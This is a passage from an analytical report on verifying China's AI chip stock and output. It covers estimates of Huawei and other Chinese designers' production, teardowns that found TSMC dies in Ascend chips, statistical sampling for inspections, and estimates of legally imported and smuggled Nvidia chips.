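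The formula can expose some mistakes. Patel and colleagues write that SMIC would need at most 20,000 wafers a month to produce millions of Ascend dies per month. But 20,000 wafers carry only 1.6 million dies of the 910C's size, even if every die works. Their wafer figure would fit an output of millions of dies per year.

Huawei is also building its own plants. Patel and colleagues believe that it owns and operates a group of fabs whose combined output, according to some reports, could exceed SMIC's in 2026. They estimate that Huawei spent $7.3 billion on fab equipment in 2024, making it the world's fourth-largest buyer. Tom's Hardware mentions two dedicated plants and says that their ownership is unclear. An estimate based on SMIC's capacity would leave out the output of all these plants.

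According to UDN, Chinese chipmakers plan to produce more than 500,000 advanced wafers a month by 2030, over 15 times the 2025 figure. That may be optimistic, since Bloomberg's sources said it was unrealistic to expect Chinese companies even to triple the country's total chip output in 2026.

### Published estimates, in dies and in chips

In June 2025, Jeffrey Kessler, the Commerce Department official in charge of export controls, told Congress that Huawei could make just 200,000 Ascend chips that year, according to Bloomberg Law's *US Says Export Controls to Keep Huawei AI Output Limited in 2025* (2025). Wccftech's *China’s Huawei Can Make 200,000 Advanced AI Chips In 2025 At Most* reports that Kessler described this figure as an upper limit and, when a congressman asked whether it covered Huawei or all Chinese AI chips, said it covered only Huawei's Ascend line.

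Three months later, Patel and colleagues put Huawei's 2025 output at 805,000 Ascend chips and called the 200,000 figure "significantly off the mark". Part of this fourfold gap may exist because the two estimates counted different chips. The 805,000 includes chips whose dies came from TSMC in Taiwan, whereas the US House Select Committee on the CCP (2025) restated Kessler's 200,000 as the number Huawei could make "indigenously".

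Bloomberg's sources gave their numbers partly in dies. The fullest public account of that report, on the site of the cryptocurrency exchange MEXC, says that Huawei planned up to 1.6 million Ascend dies for 2026. It planned to make 600,000 910Cs, with two dies each, and 100,000 of a new chip with four:

> 600,000 × 2 + 100,000 × 4 = 1.6 million dies = 700,000 chips

So 1.6 million dies meant fewer than 800,000 chips. Huawei would not necessarily have made all those dies in 2026, either. IEEE ComSoc, an engineering society whose blog carried the same report, notes that the projections include dies already in Huawei's inventory and the company's internal estimates of yield.

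The Wall Street Journal's sources later said that Huawei would ship about 1.5 million AI chips in 2026. If each chip has two dies, Huawei would need 3 million dies, nearly twice Bloomberg's figure, which counts dies rather than chips.

A verifier who confused dies with finished chips could find a shortage where none existed. If a fab declared 1.6 million dies and inspectors found 700,000 chips, 900,000 would seem to be missing, although every die could be accounted for because one chip can contain several dies.

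| Year covered | Estimate for Huawei | Unit | Published | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2025 | up to 200,000 | chips | June 2025 | Commerce Department, via Bloomberg Law |
| 2025 | up to 1 million | dies, including stock | September 2025 | Bloomberg's sources, via MEXC |
| 2025 | 805,000 | chips, some with TSMC dies | September 2025 | Patel and colleagues |
| 2025 | 800,000 | chips | 2026 | Epoch AI |
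| 2026 | up to 1.6 million | dies, including stock | September 2025 | Bloomberg's sources, via MEXC |
| 2026 | about 1.5 million | chips | July 2026 | Wall Street Journal's sources, via UDN |
| 2026 | about 750,000 | Ascend 950-series chips only | 2026 | UDN; Tom's Hardware |
| 2026 | 1.5 million | chips | 2026 | Epoch AI |

The estimates still differ when they are all converted into chips. In September 2025, Bloomberg's sources expected about 300,000 910Cs that year, while Patel and colleagues expected 653,000.

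The later figures agree better, but they are not independent. Epoch AI's 1.5 million consists of 430,000 910Cs, 750,000 950PRs (the version of the 950 with cheaper memory) and 320,000 950DTs (the version with faster memory). Epoch took the 950PR figure from a Tom's Hardware report of Huawei's plans. The Journal also gives 750,000 for the 950 series, and its sources may have been describing the same plan. If Huawei falls short of its plans, these estimates could all be too high.

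Second-hand figures are another risk, because they may not match what the source published. In *China's AI Chip Deficit*, a December 2025 analysis for the Council on Foreign Relations, McGuire assumed that Huawei would make 400,000 910Cs that year. His aggressive upper case was 800,000, which he took to be double the highest public estimate, although Patel and colleagues had published an estimate of 805,000 in September. He cites their firm as estimating only 200,000 to 300,000 finished chips.

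This hardly matters for McGuire's argument that Huawei cannot catch up with Nvidia. Even his upper estimate of two million chips in 2026 gives Huawei only about 4 percent of Nvidia's computing power that year. A verifier needs much greater accuracy, because 400,000 chips would be enough for eighty hidden clusters of 5,000.

### Other Chinese designers

Huawei is the largest Chinese designer of AI chips, but it accounts for only about half of the AI chips that Chinese companies have supplied so far. ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?* counts about 1.25 million from Huawei, 470,000 from Alibaba's chip unit T-Head, 200,000 from Baidu's Kunlunxin, 170,000 from Cambricon, 160,000 from Hygon, and nearly 200,000 from five smaller firms combined.

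Companies other than Huawei supplied about 49 percent of the chips but only 23 percent of the computing power, because most of their chips are weaker. ChinaTalk estimates the total computing power at 904,000 H100-equivalents, with a 90 percent range from 560,000 to 1.1 million. An estimate that counted only Huawei's chips would miss more than a million chips that inspectors would have to find.

ChinaTalk sorts the chips by designer, which does not show where the dies were made. The Chinese designer Biren, for example, used a foreign fab for its BR100 chip before American controls blocked this in 2022. Chips with foreign dies belong in the national balance, but counting them would inflate any estimate of what Chinese fabs can make.

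Published forecasts show Cambricon growing fastest. 3DTested reports a JP Morgan estimate that SMIC would make 25,000 to 30,000 large chips for Cambricon in 2025 and 300,000 to 350,000 in 2026. Cambricon itself is aiming for 500,000 in 2026, according to James, a technology journalist, who names yield as the main risk. Adding either 2026 figure to the 1.5 million for Huawei gives a national total of 1.8 to 2 million chips, not counting other companies.

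Internet companies that design their own chips will be harder to follow. *Huawei and Cambricon tighten grip on China's AI chip market* (Deng, 2026) reports that the research firm TrendForce expects such chips to take 23 percent of China's AI server market in 2026. If Alibaba installs a T-Head chip in its own data centre, analysts may have no outside sale to find. Public filings help more with independent firms. ChinaTalk expects the prospectuses of companies preparing to sell shares to reveal more about their revenue and shipments.

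Some widely quoted totals measure the computing power China has or can access, rather than its chip output. The investment research firm Bernstein estimates that China's AI computing power in 2025 was 14 percent of America's, according to UDN. ServerNews' *Китай обходит санкции США через облака* cites an estimate by the Institute for Progress, a Washington think tank, that China has access to the equivalent of 4.6 million H100s. That total includes imports, smuggled chips and computers that Chinese companies rent abroad, so it cannot be used as the figure for domestic production.

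### Which inputs cause the spread

The share of wafers that goes to AI chips causes the most uncertainty. At the yields in the first table, making 750,000 Ascend 950s a year takes only about 1,700 to 2,900 wafers a month, or 3 to 5 percent of the 60,000 a month that Patel and colleagues forecast for SMIC in 2026. If SMIC used all 60,000 for the same chip, it could in principle make the dies for 16 to 27 million chips a year.

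Most of the other wafers carry phone processors and other chips, and phone shipments allow a rough check. *Huawei’s Kirin 9050 series has been mass-produced* (2026), from the Chinese state newspaper Global Times, reports that Huawei has shipped over 100 million devices with its own Kirin processors since 2023. If each device contained one 137 mm² die and 70 percent of those dies worked, a wafer would provide about 320 working dies. Huawei would then have used about 310,000 wafers in three years, or roughly 8,000 a month. Real Kirin dies vary in size and yield, so this estimate could easily be wrong by a tenth, or 800 wafers a month. Over a year, that many wafers could carry the dies for 210,000 to 360,000 Ascend 950s.

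Sources also disagree about which input limits production. Patel and colleagues think it is high-bandwidth memory, and expected SMIC to make more Ascend dies in 2025 than Huawei could finish. Epoch AI agrees, and built its 2026 estimate from memory supplies instead of wafers. But UDN reports that Liang Wenfeng, the founder of DeepSeek, recently told investors that the main problem until 2028 is a shortage of advanced manufacturing capacity. If he is right, SMIC's yields or wafer numbers may be worse than the outside estimates. If memory is the limit, working dies are piling up, and some will become chips in a later year.

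The delay between starting a wafer and finishing its chips has a similar effect. JP Morgan estimates that a wafer spends about six months in the fab and that packaging takes two more. Most of the chips that Huawei finishes in 2026 therefore come from wafers that SMIC started between May 2025 and April 2026, when capacity was lower than at the end of 2026. When production is growing fast, multiplying the number of wafers started in 2026 by the yield would overstate the number of chips finished that year.

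Packaging yield affects output less than die yield does. Raising packaging yield from Epoch AI's figure of 80 percent to 100 percent would increase output by a quarter, while raising the 910C's die yield from 20 to 50 percent would multiply output by two and a half.

### What an outside estimate can rule out

Outside estimates are accurate enough for inspectors to catch a very large lie. If China declared that Huawei had made 300,000 AI chips in 2026, inspectors could point to estimates five times as high and ask for an explanation. They could also compare the declaration with known orders. DeepSeek's planned data centre in Inner Mongolia would need 160,000 Ascend 950DTs, half the number of 950DTs that Epoch AI expects Huawei to make in 2026. Once those chips were installed, a declaration of 100,000 would be hard to believe.

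An estimate can also provide a ceiling, but one based on wafers alone is very high. At the more favourable yields, a country with 60,000 advanced wafers a month could make up to 27 million Ascend 950s a year. Using evidence about memory and packaging lowers that ceiling considerably but requires more guesses.

A small diversion, however, would take up only a few hours of a fab's output. Suppose the agreement allows fewer than 5,000 undeclared H100-equivalents. An Ascend 950 has about half the computing power of an H100, so a state would need roughly 10,000 of them to reach the limit. Their dies would fit on about 260 to 460 wafers, or three to six hours of output for a fab that processes 60,000 wafers a month. If Chinese fabs ever reach 500,000 a month, the same batch would be well under an hour of their output.

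Ten thousand hidden chips are also only 0.7 percent of Epoch AI's estimate of 1.5 million for 2026. If an analyst put the die yield at 38 percent and the true figure was 39, actual output would be 2.6 percent higher than estimated, a difference of about 39,000 chips, or nearly four times the hidden batch. To detect that batch, the analyst would have to know the yield to within about a quarter of a percentage point and have similarly accurate figures for wafers and packaging.

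Better leaks and more satellite pictures could narrow the published range of estimates, but probably not enough for certification. That would require someone to count the wafers and record the yields inside the fabs.

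## Teardowns and the TSMC dies inside Huawei's Ascend chips

Counting every wafer in Chinese fabs would still miss some of China's AI chips, because Huawei has built many of its Ascend chips with dies from TSMC in Taiwan. Outsiders learned this in 2024 from a teardown, in which a laboratory takes a chip apart to identify its parts and who made them. Inspectors could use teardowns to check whether the chips a country presents as domestic came from its own fabs.

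### How a teardown works

*Is SMIC N+3's Metal Pitch Smaller than Intel 18A's?* (Ahmad and Wagner, 2026) describes a teardown of the Kirin 9030, a Huawei phone processor, at SemiAnalysis's new laboratory in Oregon. A laboratory would tear down an AI chip in much the same way.

A teardown starts with obtaining the chip, and preferably several, because two products with the same name can contain different parts. Ahmad and Wagner found memory from both Samsung and CXMT, a Chinese memory maker, in phones of the same 16-gigabyte version.

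Technicians can X-ray the package before they open it. Computed tomography combines many X-ray images into a three-dimensional picture that shows the number and size of the dies inside. Size can be a clue to the maker. The CXMT memory dies, for example, had about the dimensions that Ahmad and Wagner expected from CXMT's G4 process. X-rays are becoming more important because Huawei has begun to stack its processor dies, and a photograph from above could miss a die in the stack. Bùi's *Teardown shows Huawei Kirin 9050 Pro uses a 3D V-Cache-like stacked design* reports such stacking in a later phone chip.

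Opening the package exposes the makers' markings. One Samsung memory die carried the letters SEC, a Samsung mark, and the CXMT package carried a part number and a code for week 45 of 2025. Markings are the quickest way to identify a maker, but a company that wants to hide who made a chip can remove or change them. A package's date code gives only the date of packaging, and the die inside may be years older.

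The laboratory then photographs the die under a microscope to record the layout of its processor cores, memory and other blocks. Matching photographs are good evidence that two dies share a design, but they do not establish when either die was made.

To identify the process, technicians cut a slice of the die thin enough for electrons to pass through and examine it with a transmission electron microscope. In processes of this class, each transistor has thin upright fins of silicon that carry the current, and a gate across the fins switches the current on and off. The fab's process largely determines the shape and spacing of the fins and gates, so technicians measure them and compare the results with a chip from a known fab. Ahmad and Wagner used the Helio G99 as the reference, a cheap phone processor that Taiwan's MediaTek designs and TSMC makes on its N6 process.

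| Measurement | Kirin 9030 (SMIC N+3) | Helio G99 (TSMC N6) |
|---|---|---|
| Distance between fins | 30–32 nm | 34 nm |
| Height of a fin relative to its width | 9.5 to 1 | 7.8 to 1 |
| Distance between gates | 57 nm | 57 nm |
| Height of a standard cell, the basic block of the layout | 228 nm | 240 nm |
| Electrical contact directly above the working part of the transistor | yes | no |

The gates are equally far apart in both chips, so a laboratory that measured nothing else could have confused the two processes. Cell height distinguishes them, and also distinguishes N+3 from SMIC's older N+2, whose cells are 252 nm high. Ahmad and Wagner warn that their fin measurements come from a handful of cuts and are approximate. But the Canadian research firm TechInsights also identified the process as N+3 from its own measurements, in *SMIC N+3 Confirmed*. The firm has since used such measurements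 to reconstruct the steps SMIC takes to make the chip, in *HiSilicon Kirin 9030 Pro Process Flow Analysis*. Inspectors could use such a reconstruction to judge how many wafers a fab's machines can process.

Identifying the process used to make a die usually identifies the company that made it, but not the fab. Huawei is working with SMIC on process technology, according to Patel and colleagues, so dies from an undeclared Huawei fab might look almost the same as dies from a declared SMIC one.

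### The die in the Ascend 910B

TSMC openly made Huawei's original Ascend 910 AI chip until September 2020, when American export controls stopped it, according to Tom's Hardware's *Huawei's latest AI processors were allegedly made by TSMC*. The controls apply to TSMC's plants in Taiwan because their equipment includes American technology.

Four years later TechInsights took apart an Ascend 910B, one of Huawei's newer accelerators, and found a TSMC die inside, as Bloomberg Law's *Huawei Technologies’ Latest AI Chips Were Produced by TSMC* (2024) reported. TechInsights told TSMC before publishing the finding, and TSMC then notified the US Commerce Department, according to a source in The Japan Times (2024). In its 2024 annual report, TSMC confirms warning the American and Taiwanese authorities in October that one type of chip it made for a customer might have reached a restricted company.

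The first press accounts understated the affair. SiliconANGLE's *TSMC notifies US of potential attempt to make Huawei chip* (2024) described a "potential attempt" by a customer to get around the controls, and Tom's Hardware wrote that TSMC had discovered the plan and refused the work. Li says in *TSMC reports potential Huawei chip regulation breaches to US authorities* that TSMC went to the regulators twice, so it may have been reporting more than one event.

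An innocent explanation was also possible: the die could have been old stock, since Huawei had reportedly stockpiled chips worth billions of euros in 2020. heise online's *Surprise* cites a Huawei laptop that appeared at the end of 2023 with a processor TSMC had made in 2020. The teardown could not rule out old stock because it identified who made the die but not the year it was made.

The TSMC die in Huawei's Ascend chip matched one that TSMC was making for Sophgo, a Chinese chip designer with ties to Bitmain, which sells cryptocurrency mining equipment. TSMC was still shipping to Sophgo and stopped only after the match was found, so the dies were not just leftovers from 2020. In a Reuters report carried by Claims Journal (2025), TSMC said that it had not supplied Huawei since mid-September 2020 and was cooperating with the Commerce Department. Sophgo denied any business relationship with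 Huawei.

TSMC's statement can be true if it refers only to direct sales. Sophgo's denial is harder to reconcile with the match, although dies can pass through several companies. In November 2024 the US government ordered TSMC to stop sending Chinese customers any chips at 7 nm or below that were suitable for AI. In January 2025 it added Sophgo to the trade blacklist that already covered Huawei, so it evidently did not accept Sophgo's denial.

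### Two million dies or three million

Government officials told the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington think tank, that TSMC had made more than two million 910B dies and that Huawei had all of them. Tom's Hardware's *Huawei reportedly acquired two million Ascend 910 AI chips from TSMC* quotes the think tank's report, which leaves open whether the officials were right. Lennart Heim, a researcher at RAND, told Reuters that TSMC had made nearly three million chips matching Sophgo's order and that they had probably gone to Huawei. Reuters doesn't explain how he reached that figure. Patel and colleagues put the number at more than 2.9 million.

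These figures are consistent, since "more than two million" is a minimum. But no public count from TSMC's production records confirms any of them, and the two higher figures may share a source.

SemiAnalysis initially gave a much lower number. In October 2024, *Fab Whack-A-Mole* (Patel, Eliahou Ontiveros and Kundojjala, 2024) said that Huawei had obtained "thousands" of TSMC wafers through Bitmain, Sophgo and other Chinese design firms, and called this a low volume compared with SMIC's own production of the 910B. About 80 dies of this size fit on a wafer, so 2.9 million dies would need at least 36,000 wafers even if every die worked. Unless "thousands" meant tens of thousands, the firm's estimate at least tripled within a year.

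SemiAnalysis also changed its view of SMIC. By April 2025, it said that TSMC had made the dies in the vast majority of 910Bs and 910Cs. It also said that the US government, TechInsights and others had acquired samples of both chips, and that every sample contained TSMC dies.

An analyst who had treated each Ascend chip as evidence of Chinese production could have been badly wrong. Patel and colleagues expected 805,000 Ascend chips in 2025, 653,000 of them 910Cs, and count another 507,000 shipped in 2024, mostly 910Bs. If each 910C used two dies and every other chip used one, Huawei needed roughly 2 to 2.2 million dies for the two years. Epoch AI's figure of a 20 percent loss in packaging raises the total to between 2.5 and 2.8 million. TSMC's 2.9 million dies would have been enough for both years' chips.

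The same analysts say that SMIC was also making Ascend dies and that some of them went into these chips. But the number of chips Huawei shipped does not by itself show that SMIC made any of the dies. In the national balance, the TSMC dies count as imports, or as opening stock if Huawei still holds them when monitoring starts.

### The fine that TSMC has apparently not paid

Two people familiar with the American investigation told Reuters in April 2025 that TSMC could have to pay a penalty of $1 billion or more. The rules allow a penalty of up to twice the value of the forbidden sales. SemiAnalysis estimated that Huawei bought about $500 million of wafers through Sophgo, which would make the maximum penalty about $1 billion, though this estimate and the figure given to Reuters may not be independent.

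Several publications then treated the fine as settled. Notebookcheck, for example, wrote that TSMC "got fined $1 billion", but that had almost certainly not happened by early 2026. Mondaq's *Applied Materials Enforcement Action* reports that in February 2026 the American equipment maker Applied Materials agreed to pay about $252 million over shipments to SMIC. This was the second-highest penalty ever imposed by the export-control agency BIS in a standalone case. The highest was presumably the $300 million that the disk-drive maker Seagate agreed to pay in 2023 for selling to Huawei. TSMC does not appear to have been penalized since.

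A charge against TSMC would have helped a verifier, because the Commerce Department normally opens such a case with a letter that gives the dates and value of the sales. Outsiders could have used those figures to test the estimates of two and three million dies.

### Foreign memory in the Ascend 910C

The 910C also contained foreign parts. TechInsights (2025) announced in August 2025 that it had completed its first analyses of the chip. In October it said that it had found TSMC dies and components from the South Korean companies Samsung and SK Hynix in multiple samples, according to Bloomberg Law's *Huawei Used TSMC, Samsung, SK Hynix Components in Top AI Chips* (2025). The memory was HBM2E, an older generation of high-bandwidth memory. A forum copy of the Bloomberg article, *华为昇腾910C芯片被曝使用台积电、三星和SK海力士的先进组件*, adds that the Samsung and SK Hynix parts were in two different samples, so a laboratory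 that had opened only one of those chips would have missed one of the two suppliers.

TSMC replied that this chip was made with the same die that TechInsights had analysed in October 2024, "not with a more recently manufactured die". If so, Huawei was still using up dies from the Sophgo order. A teardown can confirm that the design is the same, but the process measurements probably wouldn't show whether TSMC had made the die after October 2024. Checking TSMC's claim would require its production records.

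Huawei's newer Ascend 950 chips may be more fully Chinese, since SMIC reportedly makes their dies. *Превосходство над Nvidia Blackwell?* (2026), from a Russian technology site, reports that the chips also use Huawei's own high-bandwidth memory. No laboratory appears to have published a teardown of a 950, so these claims rest on company statements and press reports.

Technicians might easily test the claim about memory with a cross-section. High-bandwidth memory usually connects its layers with vertical wires through the silicon. The programme for a 2027 chip conference describes a Huawei memory that instead bonds five stacked wafers directly to one another and to a control chip. If the 950's memory has that structure, a cut through the stack would distinguish it from the common type. The technicians would still have to measure the memory dies to find out who made them, because "Huawei's own"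 may refer only to the design.

### What TSMC's records would have told an inspector

If an inspectorate had asked TSMC in 2024 how many dies it had sold to Huawei since September 2020, TSMC could have answered "none" in good faith, because its customer on paper was Sophgo. TSMC's annual report says that its position in the supply chain "inherently limits its visibility" into who ends up using its chips (quoted in Bloomberg Law, *TSMC Warns of Limits of Ability to Keep Its AI Chips*, 2025).

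That fairly describes what TSMC knows about users, but TSMC could see what it was making. Tom's Hardware's *TSMC faces $1 billion US fine for making chips for blacklisted Huawei* accepts that a manufacturer cannot tell who originally developed a design. It argues that this design should still have made TSMC suspicious, because it had tens of billions of transistors and came from a little-known associate of a bitcoin-equipment company. Heim likewise told Reuters that the die was plainly for AI and that TSMC should not have made it for any company headquartered in China.

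An inspector should therefore search a supplier's records by chip design first, then ask about the customer. For a national certificate, it may not matter who the Chinese buyer was. Adding up all the large AI dies that TSMC sent to China would have given the right total, whether the invoice named Sophgo or Huawei.

A front company outside China would cause a bigger error. In 2025 TSMC stopped working with PowerAIR, a Singapore firm, after an internal investigation raised concerns about export controls. If a firm like that ordered 500,000 dies and sent them on to China, an inspector using TSMC's invoices would put them in Singapore's balance, and they would be missing from China's until someone traced the shipments to a packaging plant.

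Fronts of this kind may still be operating. Patel and colleagues believe that Huawei has used shell companies to have TSMC make its network switches and a 5 nm general-purpose server processor. These products are not AI chips, so the balance would not include them. But if Patel and colleagues are right, Huawei's access to TSMC did not depend on Sophgo alone.

An American rule that took effect on 19 November 2026 requires foreign fabs to investigate their customers thoroughly. Fabs must also presume that a processor die made at the 16/14 nm node or below is an advanced computing chip if it has enough transistors, unless an approved designer attests otherwise. The Vanguard USA's *TSMC Reportedly Holds Shipments Under New BIS Chip Rule* (2026) relays a Nikkei Asia report that TSMC has put several shipments on hold while it reviews them. TSMC has not confirmed this.

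A treaty could borrow that presumption and send the results to international inspectors. It would probably have caught the Sophgo order, since the design was large, advanced and from a company with no obvious use for it. However, the rule also affects phone and car chips, and a source told Nikkei Asia that many designers would face delays.

### How many chips to take apart

A teardown shows the origin of one chip. To learn about a million chips, inspectors would need to tear down a random sample, and could then only estimate the share that contains foreign dies.

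Suppose a country declares that all its AI chips contain domestic dies, and inspectors take apart 30 chips chosen at random without finding a foreign one. If the true share of chips with foreign dies is p, the chance of this result is (1 − p)³⁰. The usual standard of 95 percent confidence rules out any share for which that chance is below 5 percent:

> (1 − p)³⁰ = 0.05, so p = 1 − 0.05^(1/30) ≈ 0.095

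Almost 10 percent of the chips could therefore contain foreign dies even if 30 teardowns reveal none. Dividing three by the number of chips examined gives approximately this upper limit. The table applies the exact formula to a stock of 1.5 million chips, Epoch AI's estimate of Huawei's output for 2026.

| Chips examined, none with foreign dies | Largest compatible share | Chips with foreign dies that could remain |
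|---|---|---|
| 10 | 26% | 390,000 |
| 30 | 9.5% | 140,000 |
| 100 | 3.0% | 44,000 |
| 300 | 1.0% | 15,000 |
| 1,000 | 0.3% | 4,500 |

Thirty teardowns are more than enough to detect a large false declaration. If China attributed a million Ascend chips to old TSMC dies to conceal SMIC's production, and half of them really contained SMIC dies, inspectors would almost certainly find one within the first ten teardowns. Smaller batches are much harder to detect. Inspectors would have to destroy about 450 chips to have a 95 percent chance of finding at least one of 10,000 with smuggled dies among 1.5 million.

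The laboratory could reduce its work by using the electron microscope on only a few chips. The same circuit needs a different layout at TSMC than at SMIC because the two companies' cells differ in size. Once the laboratory has a confirmed example from each company, a photograph of the die should be enough to sort most of the remaining chips.

The formula does not apply to chips that a laboratory buys on the market, because the sellers decide which chips are available. Chips that Huawei delivers to the army or to a secret project may never be resold. Age also matters. Huawei relied on TSMC dies while SMIC was increasing its output, so a laboratory may learn little from a chip bought in 2025 about the wafers that SMIC was processing at the time. The eight chips in one server probably come from the same batch, in which case 30 chips from four servers are closer to four independent draws than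 to 30.

The samples that SemiAnalysis mentions have all these weaknesses, and SemiAnalysis does not say how many there were. Even if ten randomly chosen chips had all contained TSMC dies, a quarter of Huawei's output could still have contained SMIC dies.

Under an agreement, inspectors could draw serial numbers at random from the country's declared register, seal the matching chips the same day and send them to a laboratory that both sides accept. That would remove the sellers' influence over the sample. The sample would still miss any chips the country had never listed.

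## Counting the chips that exist before monitoring starts

A complete register has to start with the chips China already has. If China understates that opening stock, even perfect monitoring of its fabs afterwards will not reveal the error. Suppose China has 5 million AI chips on the first day and declares 4.9 million. Over the next year its fabs make 2 million more, and inspectors record every one. The register then lists 6.9 million chips, inspectors find 6.9 million, and the unaccounted-for figure is zero. It will be zero the following year too, because the 100,000 undeclared chips were never counted. Those chips will matter less as they age, but that takes years.

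### Chips that China bought legally

Legal imports are the best-documented part of the chip stock because the sellers are public companies outside China. ChinaTalk estimates these imports from company accounts and Epoch AI's data.

| Chip | Main period of legal sales | Chips | H100-equivalents |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nvidia A100 | 2020 to October 2022 | 198,000 | 62,000 |
| Nvidia A800 | October 2022 to October 2023 | 121,000 | 38,000 |
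| Nvidia H800 | October 2022 to October 2023 | 116,000 | 116,000 |
| Nvidia H20 | 2024 to April 2025 | 1,495,000 | 224,000 |
| AMD MI250X and MI308X | 2020 to 2025 | 36,000 | 22,000 |
| Total | | 1.97 million | about 463,000 |

The H20 makes up three-quarters of these chips but less than half of their computing power, because Nvidia slowed it down to comply with American export controls. ChinaTalk's 90 percent range for the total is 395,000 to 570,000 H100-equivalents. Most of the uncertainty comes from the A100, which Nvidia sold all over the world. An inspectorate with Nvidia's invoices could replace the estimate with a count, but it would still have to find the chips, since a Chinese company can buy a chip and install it in Malaysia.

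H20 sales stopped in April 2025, when Washington began requiring a licence. According to Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026), Washington lifted that restriction in July, but Beijing then restricted H20 imports.

The more powerful H200 became legal to import in January 2026. American rules cap total shipments to China at half the volume shipped to American customers, and Tang and Tran cite an estimate that this would allow just under a million chips. *US licenses widen Nvidia H200 access in China, but shipments remain minimal* (Li, 2026) described deliveries in July as negligible, and *H200 AI GPUs finally reach China under case-by-case import licenses* (James, 2026) reported the first deliveries in August. Each buyer's American licence was thought to cover up to 100,000 chips, but most of those chips had to stay outside the mainland.

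In November Nvidia stopped shipping licensed Hopper-generation chips, which include the H20 and the H200, to China, according to its interim chief executive, Colette Kress. The Straits Times' *Nvidia stops selling AI chips to China despite US approval* reports that she gave no reason. The American government still allows sales of both models to vetted Chinese firms, according to The Indian Express' *Nvidia stops shipping AI chips to China as pressure mounts*, so shipments could resume.

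The number of H200s China now has depends partly on whether Hong Kong counts as part of China. *Nvidia Stops Shipping US-Approved H200 AI Chips To China*, from Republic World, relays Reuters reports that several large internet companies had obtained about 10,000 each, and that around 600,000 more were in Hong Kong because Beijing had not approved large-scale imports. An H200 does arithmetic about as fast as an H100. If the agreement includes Hong Kong, the chips held there would more than double the computing power of all China's earlier legal imports.

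The 600,000 figure is hard to reconcile with Nvidia's accounts. Nvidia reported $2.4 billion of licensed Hopper sales to China in the quarter ending 25 October, and Financial Express' *Has Nvidia stopped US-approved H200 shipments to China* warns that those sales may not all be H200s. Even if they were, 600,000 chips would work out at only $4,000 each. An H100 cost about $31,000 in 2025, and at that price $2.4 billion would buy about 77,000 chips. Nvidia may have booked most of the sales in other quarters, or the Hong Kong figure may be wrong. An inspector could settle this quickly by checking the invoices and visiting the warehouses.

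### Smuggled chips

Nobody has a comparable set of accounts for smuggled chips. The published estimates differ widely, and each has a wide range of its own.

| Estimate | Period | Chips | H100-equivalents (90 percent range) |
|---|---|---|---|
| CNAS | 2024 | 140,000 | not given |
| ChinaTalk | through 2025 | 378,000 | 452,000 (194,000 to 1.3 million) |
| Epoch AI | through 2025 | 466,000 | 660,000 (290,000 to 1.6 million) |
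| Scher and colleagues | to late 2025 | 100,000 to 1 million H100s | same as the chip count |

The earliest of these is in *Countering AI Chip Smuggling Has Become a National Security Priority* (2025), from the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank. CNAS modelled two routes. In one, shell companies buy small batches from resellers and re-export them. In the other, smugglers set up real cloud companies abroad, order large numbers of chips directly from server makers and send some of them on to China. CNAS assigned a range of values to each unknown, such as the number of front companies, and ran the model many times with random draws from those ranges. The results ranged from 10,000 to several hundred thousand smuggled chips.

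As a rough check, CNAS also searched three Chinese online marketplaces and found 132 listings for restricted chips. The sellers' stock claims implied about 100,000 H100s, but CNAS calls the data patchy and likely unreliable.

Epoch AI blended two estimates of the number of smuggled chips. For the first, it added up the chips in indictments and press investigations, which came to nearly 300,000 H100-equivalents. It then discounted that total for false or exaggerated allegations and scaled it up for undetected smuggling, to get about 530,000. For the second, it followed CNAS and multiplied the number of sellers in China by the number of chips each one handles, which gave about 700,000.

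The weakest input is the share of smuggling that gets detected. Epoch assumes 25 percent, with a range from 10 to 80 percent, and bases this partly on detection rates for tax evasion and corporate fraud. The same detected cases imply eight times as many smuggled chips at a 10 percent detection rate as at 80 percent.

The overlap between these estimates only weakly confirms them, because ChinaTalk started from CNAS's figure for 2024 and Epoch borrowed part of CNAS's model. The estimates also change a lot with each new case. ChinaTalk's estimate for 2025 alone rose from 240,000 to 312,000 H100-equivalents after a single indictment. Scher and colleagues give no method or source for their range.

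Customs records offer a more independent check. Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI* reports that China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024 and 2025, while Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of exports to China. The $3.2 billion gap would buy roughly 100,000 chips at about $31,000 each. The Chinese records were more complete in this case, so an inspectorate should ask for them even if it doubts the government that keeps them.

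Searching for individual shipments finds far less. C4ADS (2026) traced 50 shipments of restricted Nvidia chips through Vietnam, India and Malaysia. They were worth $13.4 million in total, or 0.4 percent of the gap in the Malaysian figures. C4ADS says its findings almost certainly understate the total.

### What the prosecutions add

One case accounts for most of the chips in the American prosecutions of 2025 and 2026. In March 2026, US authorities arrested Yih-Shyan Liaw, a co-founder of the server maker Super Micro Computer (Supermicro). Prosecutors allege that he and others diverted servers worth $2.5 billion, which Epoch AI estimates is equivalent to about 80,000 chips. According to the indictment, most of the diverted servers went to China, including $510 million worth in April and May 2025. Prosecutors have not yet proved these allegations in court.

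The 2025 cases are much smaller. Epoch AI's list attributes 1,776 H100s to Hao Global, about 1,600 chips to ALX Solutions and 400 A100s to Janford Realtor. According to a plea deal, the Hao Global chips reached China. BISI's *AI Chip Smuggling* mentions another case, from March 2026, over an alleged $170 million scheme.

BISI also reports an allegation that the Supermicro defendants used dummy equipment to pass audits. An inspector who only counted racks would miss this, but authenticating each chip would probably reveal it, at least for chip models that support authentication.

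The prosecutors' files could also help test a Chinese register. Suppose prosecutors have the serial numbers of 5,000 smuggled chips, and China submits its register before seeing the list. If the register contains 4,000 of the 5,000, it probably covers about 80 percent of smuggled chips. If it lists 400,000 smuggled chips in all, the true total would be about 500,000. Ecologists estimate the number of fish in a lake in much the same way. But the method assumes that the known chips resemble the unknown ones, and chips that a secret state project bought are probably less likely than other smuggled chips to appear in either list.

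Inspectors could also look for hidden chips by subtracting the chips they can locate from the number sold. If every other country registered its Nvidia chips, any that Nvidia had sold and nobody could find might have reached China. Bloomberg did this on a small scale when it investigated Megaspeed, a Singapore importer. Megaspeed had imported at least 136,000 Nvidia processors, but Nvidia's own catalogue of Megaspeed's sites listed the equivalent of about 86,000. Epoch AI thinks it possible that none of the missing 50,000 reached China. A worldwide estimate would be much less precise. Chip designers have sold about 20 million H100-equivalents, so a 1 percent error would be 200,000.

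Chinese owners may have reasons not to declare their chips even if their government wants an honest count. Selling these chips is legal inside China, but a serial number on the register could lead American prosecutors to the supplier. An agreement would probably need to bar those prosecutors from using the register.

### Chinese chips, spare dies and dead chips

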